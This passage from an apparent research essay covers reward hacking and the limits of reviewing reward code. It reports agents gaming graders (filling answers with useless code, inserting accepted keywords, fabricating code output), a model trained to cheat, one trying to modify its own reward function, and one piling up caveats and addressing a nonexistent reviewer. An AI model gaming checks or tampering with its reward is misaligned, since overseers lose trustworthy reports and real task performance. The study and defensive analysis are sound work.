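The rule predicts exploitation around step 82 in test A and step 84 in test B. Exploitation took hold at step 60 in both, earlier than predicted but within the ranges recorded before training, roughly steps 45 to 155.

### Predictions recorded before training

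The main experiment had 36 training runs with seven graders. For 33 of the runs, Lyu and colleagues added all 14 patterns to the policy's fine-tuning data, at rates from 0.3% to 4%. The policy exploited the grader in 12 runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest acceptance rate in six and the highest sampling rate in two.

They then repeated four runs with one pattern blocked, as if a designer had patched it, and recorded their predictions before training. Predictions of the first exploited pattern were right in three of the four runs when based on exposure, and in none when based on acceptance alone. They had deliberately chosen runs in which the two measures disagreed, so acceptance had to be wrong whenever exposure was right. The result is good evidence that exposure better predicts which pattern is exploited first, but the score of zero understates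 how useful acceptance is. The two measures were close at predicting which patterns a policy would exploit at all. A randomly chosen exploited pattern had a higher exposure than a randomly chosen unexploited one 97% of the time, and a higher acceptance rate 94% of the time.

The wrong prediction arose because the formula does not account for how often the grader accepts the policy's answers overall. Training used GRPO, a common method that samples several answers to each problem and makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average. The grader accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time and the policy's answers overall 26% of the time. Producing the pattern was therefore hardly better than answering normally, and the policy did not learn it.

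The same comparison with the group explains why the policy exploited graders only on hard problems. With eight answers per group and a share q accepted, an accepted answer gets a learning signal of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

The more vulnerable graders accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems, which gives a signal of 1.9, and about 64% of answers to easy problems, which gives 0.7. An undeserved reward therefore has much more influence on problems the policy rarely solves.

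A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers did not help predict exploitation. Fine-tuning one grader raised its accuracy from 93.3% to 97.9%, but on hard problems the policy exploited the fine-tuned version in all three runs and the original in only one.

A fault with low exposure can still be exploited later. In three of the six runs with two added patterns, the less exposed pattern had replaced the first by step 300. The grader accepted this second pattern more often, which gave it an advantage once the policy was producing the first pattern most of the time. Blocking the pattern that would have come first delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps in the two runs where this was tested. A designer can use exposure to decide which fault to fix first, but fixing only that one may not help for long.

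The main limitation is that Lyu and colleagues planted the patterns. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model fitted any of the 14 patterns. Even if a grader accepted all 19, the exposure would be below 0.03, or less than one reward every 30 steps. Runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps, though longer runs with more capable policies might show some. Such policies may also find patterns that nobody has listed, so p and a could not be measured for them.

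The formula also fits the hovering fault in the cube program, where the equivalent of a is 1 but p is practically zero early in training.

### An exploit that developed during training

A grader built by researchers at Meta shows how an exploit can emerge without being planted. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which AI agents carry out tasks in simulated phone apps. The grader compares each action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a correct sequence written by a person. Details such as an email's identifier must match exactly, while a language model judges free text.

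When Froger and colleagues trained an agent against an early version, the agent learned to exploit search tasks, where the only action to check is the final message to the user. It filled the message with increasingly complicated code that contained no useful answer, and the language model accepted it. The researchers added a check on message style, which they report stopped this exploit and prevented further ones.

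They also tested the grader on altered versions of the correct action sequences, knowing in advance whether each version should pass or fail. They warn that such tests "only catch anticipated behaviors" and may not resemble what a real agent does, so they also ran agents on the benchmark and labelled 450 of the trajectories by hand. The grader's verdicts matched 98% of the labels, and 99% of the trajectories it accepted were correct. A simpler grader, in which a language model judged everything at once, matched 72% of the labels, and 53% of the trajectories it accepted were correct.

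The hand-labelled trajectories are better evidence than the altered ones, but they only show how the grader handles agents that have not yet trained against it. The exploit grew more elaborate during training, so a sample from the starting policy might have contained little sign of it. It would be sensible to also label new samples taken during training.

### How much harm a missed fault does

A policy that exploits a fault doesn't always end up much worse at the task. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment (its main analyses were fixed in advance). Zhang trained a small coding model on the same 250 tasks with two different graders. One used the original human-written tests, about three per task, and the other used about 100 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang did five training runs of 400 steps with each grader.

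On new tasks, the models trained with the stronger tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher than those trained with the weak tests, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had decided beforehand that a gap below 1.5 points would count as small. The weak tests did reward some wrong answers. About 15% of the answers they accepted failed the stronger tests, and close to half of those were definitely wrong. Many of the rest failed for other reasons, including mistakes in the stronger tests.

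A small audit before training predicted where this would happen. Zhang sampled 16 answers per task from the starting model and calculated the share of passing answers that failed the stronger tests. Across tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of undeserved rewards during training. The audit used the policy's own answers, so, like exposure, it took account of how often the policy made each mistake, which Rajan's attacker could not measure.

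The share of undeserved rewards did not grow over the 400 steps, or over 800 steps with two other small models. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes, so training seems to have kept existing errors rather than taught the models to exploit the tests. One likely reason is that the errors had little in common. In the most frequent case, all 55 wrong programs were different, so there was no single trick for a model to learn.

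When one trick works on every problem, the harm can be much greater. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added deliberate faults to an otherwise perfect grader for decimal arithmetic. Random errors and faults that rejected correct answers in a particular format slowed training but hardly changed the final result. Faults that accepted wrong answers were more serious. When the grader accepted answers that were merely close, the models stopped improving early because nearly everything they wrote earned a reward.

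In other runs the grader accepted any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was a polite opener, the models added it and otherwise solved the problems normally, so their accuracy rose and then levelled off too early. When the word was the name of a programming language, the models began to write code and make up its output, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero.

To predict which of these would happen, Egashira and colleagues measured how well each pattern goes with correct answers:

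C(t) = the average of A*(y) over all outputs y that contain pattern t

A*(y) is how many standard deviations the true reward for y is above or below the average for the same problem. Patterns that were common at the start led to collapse if C was negative and mostly led to a plateau if C was positive. Rare patterns with a negative C tended to die out. The grader's initial error rate did not predict the outcome. In one comparison, accepting near misses on only one side of the correct answer led to worse results than accepting them on both sides, although it caused fewer errors at the start.

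Using the perfect grader for one step in every ten largely prevented the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required using it for one step in every two. This suggests that expensive, reliable grading is worth using during training even when the supply is limited, at least against milder faults.

### The case for cheap graders

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* that designers often don't need the best grader. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions, using different language models to grade the answers against checklists. Three leading models then scored the results. Training with an inexpensive grader, Gemma 4 26B, led to scores that were on average one percentage point below those from the best grader tested. Gemma cost almost 99% less than the method used for the final scoring. Picking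 the cheapest grader with at least 80% accuracy gave an average gap of 2.7 points.

Some losses were larger than the averages. On one set of medical questions, the cheapest choice was 6.2 points behind and achieved less than half of the possible improvement. A very weak grader left the smallest model worse than before training. Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma after seeing the results, so it may do worse elsewhere.

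Their finding conflicts with the others less than the paper's title suggests. They too found that agreement with a trusted reference did not reliably identify the best grader for training. But they did not specifically test whether the policies were exploiting their graders, and the models that scored the results might share some of the graders' weaknesses. A cheap grader may be good enough when its errors are scattered, as in Zhang's experiment, but a poor choice if a single pattern can fool it on most questions.

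### Effects beyond the graded task

Test scores also don't show whether a model's behaviour has changed elsewhere. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes an August 2026 experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find. This model, called Hacker Opus, readily cheated on tests and benchmarks. On tasks that did not involve hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model and refused to help with serious crimes. But it could be led into bad behaviour if it was told in the prompt that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

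According to this account, the damage was mostly confined to situations that resembled the faulty training. That is better than a general change of character, but it still matters for a model that does a lot of work under automatic checks. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes earlier Anthropic research with a worse result, in which learning to cheat on programming tasks led to deception and sabotage more broadly. The researchers had given that model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, so the results may differ partly because of how the models learned to cheat.

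In an alignment assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reports that biased reasoning has declined across its released models, and it suspects that updated training environments are responsible. It also says that its pre-release audits did not find signs of misalignment as serious as that seen in the incidents. Its new pre-release tests include a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the rules.

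## How much oversight a passed review gives

Readable reward code ought to make oversight easier. Ma and colleagues wanted Eureka to work without human supervision but remain compatible with human oversight, and a program that people can read and reject before training seems to offer both. But approving a program gives a person control over what the agent learns only if all of the following are true:

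1. Someone reads the program.
2. Reading it reveals what it encourages.
3. The serious faults lie in its text.
4. The accepted version is the one that trains the agent.
5. Nobody has optimised the program against the checks.

### The cost of reading

Reward programs are short, so it is reasonable to ask someone to read one. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), software practitioners had up to ten minutes to review each Python file, and the files averaged 77 lines. The Eureka program with the faulty spin penalty is less than half that long, so ten minutes should be enough to read it and do some arithmetic.

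The difficulty is the number of programs. Eureka's five searches of five rounds, with 16 programs per round, produce 5 × 5 × 16 = 400 programs per task. At ten minutes each, that is about 67 hours of reading. Covering all 29 tasks would take about 1,900 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. Reading fewer programs is much cheaper, but the reader finds faults later:

| What a person reads | Programs | Reading time per task | Training already done |
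|---|---|---|---|
| Every program | 400 | 67 hours | None under that program |
| The winner of each round | 25 | 4 hours | One round under the winner and its rivals |
| The winner of each search | 5 | 50 minutes | The whole search |
| The overall winner | 1 | 10 minutes | All five searches |

Someone who reads only the overall winner can still stop a longer training run or keep the policy off a real robot, but the training in the search has already been done. The search may also have favoured a faulty program. If its success measure ignores crushed cubes and a hard grip drops fewer cubes, programs that encourage a hard grip will tend to win, and the reader would never see a gentler program that came second. Each round also builds on the previous winner, so a fault in an early winner can persist in later programs. Reading the winner of each round would take about four hours and give a person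 a chance to stop that.

Later programs may be quicker to read, since *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests that later rounds mostly adjust the weights on existing terms. But the relative size of two terms can make hovering worthwhile, so someone would have to redo the range calculation after every change. A search can also generate all its programs at once, and a person could read 16 of them in under three hours before any training. In the same study, with 16 programs in total, spreading them over several rounds had no clear benefit on seven of ten Meta-World tasks, but a single round did worst on the other three.

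Records from ordinary software projects suggest that people often don't review machine-written code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes) that AI agents had written on GitHub. About 61% had no recorded review, and people took part in reviewing only 16%, though someone may read a change without leaving a comment. AI authorship may not be the main reason for the low rate of review, because in projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, people took part in reviewing 30% of those from agents and 31% of those from humans. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an AI agent, compared with under 2% of their comments on other people's.

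The clearest evidence from an AI developer comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). According to Xataka's account of it, *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026), Anthropic found in the spring of 2026 that it was creating training environments faster than its tools could check them, and warnings that needed a person's attention were piling up. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt much of the review process. More than 10% of the environments had a problem, and Anthropic fixed these before using them again. The problems included configuration errors, so the share with exploitable rewards was probably smaller.

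The freeze shows that a developer can stop and catch up on its reviews, but also that a company with a review process, and good reason to use it, had fallen behind. Anthropic has since said that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has also pointed to its training environments as a source of bad behaviour. The remedy Fortune describes is monitoring that sends an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and triggers an automatic pause if staff can't resolve it in that time. This could limit the damage from a faulty reward, but it does not check the reward code before training.

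### What reviewers notice

A reader can learn a lot from reward code by doing a specific calculation, such as the range calculation that exposes hovering. A general reading is less reliable. Without extra help, the practitioners who chose between rewards made up of four numbers were right only 65% of the time.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, and 65% said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones. If they still had doubts about a change, 44% said they would block it if it was AI-written, and 19% if it was human-written. People may not act as they say they do, however, so reviewers might still be too trusting of code from a capable model.

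Khojah and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they read code. People had written all of it, but the researchers labelled some sections as the work of a language model. Some participants saw a section with the label, and others saw the same section without it. Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60% when the code was more complex. The distance their eyes jumped between points, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, hardly changed. The code contained planted faults, but the study did not measure how many of them people found, so it does not show whether the extra time helped.

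*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) asked 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed revision labeled as written by a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but they accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was more complex. For reward code, complexity is a greater worry than the label, because a language model can easily add so many terms that reviewers can't follow how they interact.

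A review by another model can also influence the person checking the code. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without a review already written by a language model. Those who had the automated review concentrated on the code it flagged. They found more minor problems than the others, but the number of serious problems they found was no higher. If a language-model critic reports a badly named variable in the cube program, a person who reads that report first may check the variable and never calculate the reward for hovering.

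Reviewers can also dismiss a correct warning. Xataka reports that some of Anthropic's human reviewers marked warnings as false positives when the problems were real. To guard against this, reviewers could write down the highest-scoring behaviour they can think of before seeing any automated report, then explain in writing why each warning they reject is wrong.

### Faults outside the text

The code and the environment together determine the reward for every trajectory, so a reader with enough time could in principle work out every way to earn it. But the reader couldn't tell from them what the designer wants. For example, neither the cube program nor its simulator shows whether it matters if the cube is crushed.

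This limits how much a designer can gain by adding more checks. Suppose that three checks each catch 60% of faults and that their misses are independent. A fault gets past all three with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so they miss 6.4%. Now suppose that 30% of faults are omissions that none of the checks can see, and that each check catches 60% of the rest. The share that gets through is

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.064 ≈ 0.345

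or about 34.5%. Adding a fourth check lowers this only to 31.8%, and no number of similar checks can bring it below 30%.

An invented example shows how a designer could misjudge a pass. Of 100 programs, 20 have one fault each, and the checks never reject a good program. A designer who ignored omissions would expect 1.6% of the accepted programs to be faulty, but the true figure would be 7.9%. Omissions would account for 87% of the remaining faults, and repeating the same checks would catch almost none of these omissions.

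Checks that all come from the same task description tend to share its omissions. If the description is "place the cube on the marker", a language model will probably write reward code, unit tests and a success measure that all ignore whether the cube is damaged. A critic that compares the code with the description will find that they agree, and a person who ranks trajectories by the same sentence may also count a crushed cube as a success. The description can also be wrong, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports finding inaccurate ones during its experiments.

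Even checks that could catch the same faults may not be independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven model families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people and estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

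Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, the result is 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. If the misses of the three checks above were this strongly correlated, about 19% of the visible faults would get past all three under a standard statistical model (the beta-binomial), compared with 6.4% if the checks were independent. Reviewing reward code is a different task from judging sentences, so the correlation between reviewers' errors could be higher or lower.

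Using a model from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer, which would favour mixing developers. But it also found stronger correlations among more accurate models, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between two different kinds of automated judge. The possible causes it lists include unstated conventions and overly literal reading, though its data could not separate them. If unstated conventions are to blame, a better judge would not solve the problem, because it would still lack the same information.

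A designer can catch more omissions by bringing in new information. For example, someone who handles the cubes could list the ways a placement can go wrong before reading the task description or the code.

### Changes after approval

Ensuring that training uses the approved program should be easy. The designer can store a hash, or fingerprint, of the file and set the training software to run only that version. The time limit, discount factor and simulator version need the same check, because changing any of them can make hovering worthwhile even if the program stays the same.

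Some methods are designed to change the reward after the first draft. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes two of them. In LaRes, a language model rewrites the less successful rewards during training. R* adjusts the numbers in each reward to fit preferences produced by critic programs, which a language model also writes. Approving the first draft therefore gives little control over the final reward. A person could instead approve a rule, such as the range check, and have software apply it to each new version.

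Rewards used before the approved one may also have shaped the policy, because several systems save time by starting each policy from the best one so far. A robot that learned to hover under an old program would probably unlearn it under the potential-based version, where hovering earns nothing. But a robot that had learned to crush cubes would have no reason to stop under a program that gives full reward even when the cube is crushed. Reading the latest program would not reveal where the habit came from.

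The grader can also receive the wrong input. The investing site Webull reports, in an item on Anthropic's disclosures, that models' private reasoning leaked into reward calculations in at least an estimated 2.7% of training episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A reviewer could have read every line of those graders without finding the leak. An agent might also interfere with the reward. According to Xataka, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that had allowed reward hacking, and in later simulations the model tried to modify its own reward function. Anthropic's production models did not try this in the same tests.

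A designer can check for all of these problems by saving some trajectories from training, rescoring them with the approved file on a separate machine, and comparing the results with the rewards the agent received. Any difference means the agent did not train on the reward the reviewer approved.

### Revising until the checks pass

Sending a rejected program back for revision is reasonable, since the feedback may help the model fix the fault. But the model can instead change the program so that the check no longer detects the fault. For example, with the penalty for waiting within 5 cm of the marker, hovering at 6 cm still earns extra reward. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because fixing only the case described in the feedback is often easiest.

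Suppose again that 20 programs in 100 are faulty, and that a single check passes every good program and misses 40% of the faulty ones. What a pass means depends on what happens to the 12 programs that fail:

| What happens to the failures | Good programs accepted | Faulty programs accepted | Share of accepted programs that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer discards them | 80 | 8 | 9% |
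| The model fixes 4 and hides the fault in 8 | 84 | 16 | 16% |
| There is no check | 80 | 20 | 20% |

Revision produced four more good programs, but it also made a pass much weaker evidence that a program is good, because the feedback helped the model pass the check more than it helped the model fix the fault. Retrying without feedback would not have weakened that evidence. If the designer replaced each failure with a fresh draft from a model that had not seen the feedback, 9% of the accepted programs would still be faulty on average.

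CARD's feedback on failed comparisons seems to improve the rewards, which is a reason to keep it. But after a reward has been revised using that feedback, passing the same test is weaker evidence about behaviour outside the stored trajectories.

The same thing can happen during training. Xataka describes signs of it in February 2026, when Anthropic was training Mythos Preview. The model learned to pile up caveats because they raised its score on a reward meant to encourage honesty. It also wrote comments to a "reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer. Anthropic went back to a version of the model from three days earlier and changed the environment before continuing.

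A search that uses a model as its judge similarly favours reward programs whose policies fool the judge. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* warns that this can spread errors that the same judge may fail to detect, and cautions "against trusting current model-based feedback as the sole oversight mechanism for autonomous improvement". It also predicts that stronger reward-design methods will widen the gap between benchmark scores and natural behaviour unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. None of the 30 design choices it tested was a check before training.

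A held-out check restores some of the lost evidence. The designer sets aside trajectories, scripts or tests that the model never sees, and runs them only on the version that is otherwise ready for training. In the example, if this check caught 60% of the 16 remaining faulty programs, about 7% of the accepted programs would be faulty instead of 16%. This assumes that hiding a fault from the first check does not also hide it from the second, so the held-out cases need to differ substantially from those the model saw. For the cube program, the held-out trajectories might hold the cube at several other distances or move it back and forth.

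Once the model revises the program in response to a held-out result, that case is no longer held out and the designer needs a new one. Even a bare pass or fail reveals a little information each time. A small set also gives limited assurance. If a program handles 20 randomly chosen cases correctly, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate for cases of that kind is still about 14%.

A separate reviewer can do a similar job if they have not seen the earlier complaints and did not write the task description. Having them read the last version before a long training run takes only ten minutes per program. They are more likely to question an assumption that others have stopped noticing, particularly if they know the task from experience. A held-out test based on the original description would still pass the crushed cube, but someone who has to use the cubes afterwards would probably ask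 what condition they will be in.
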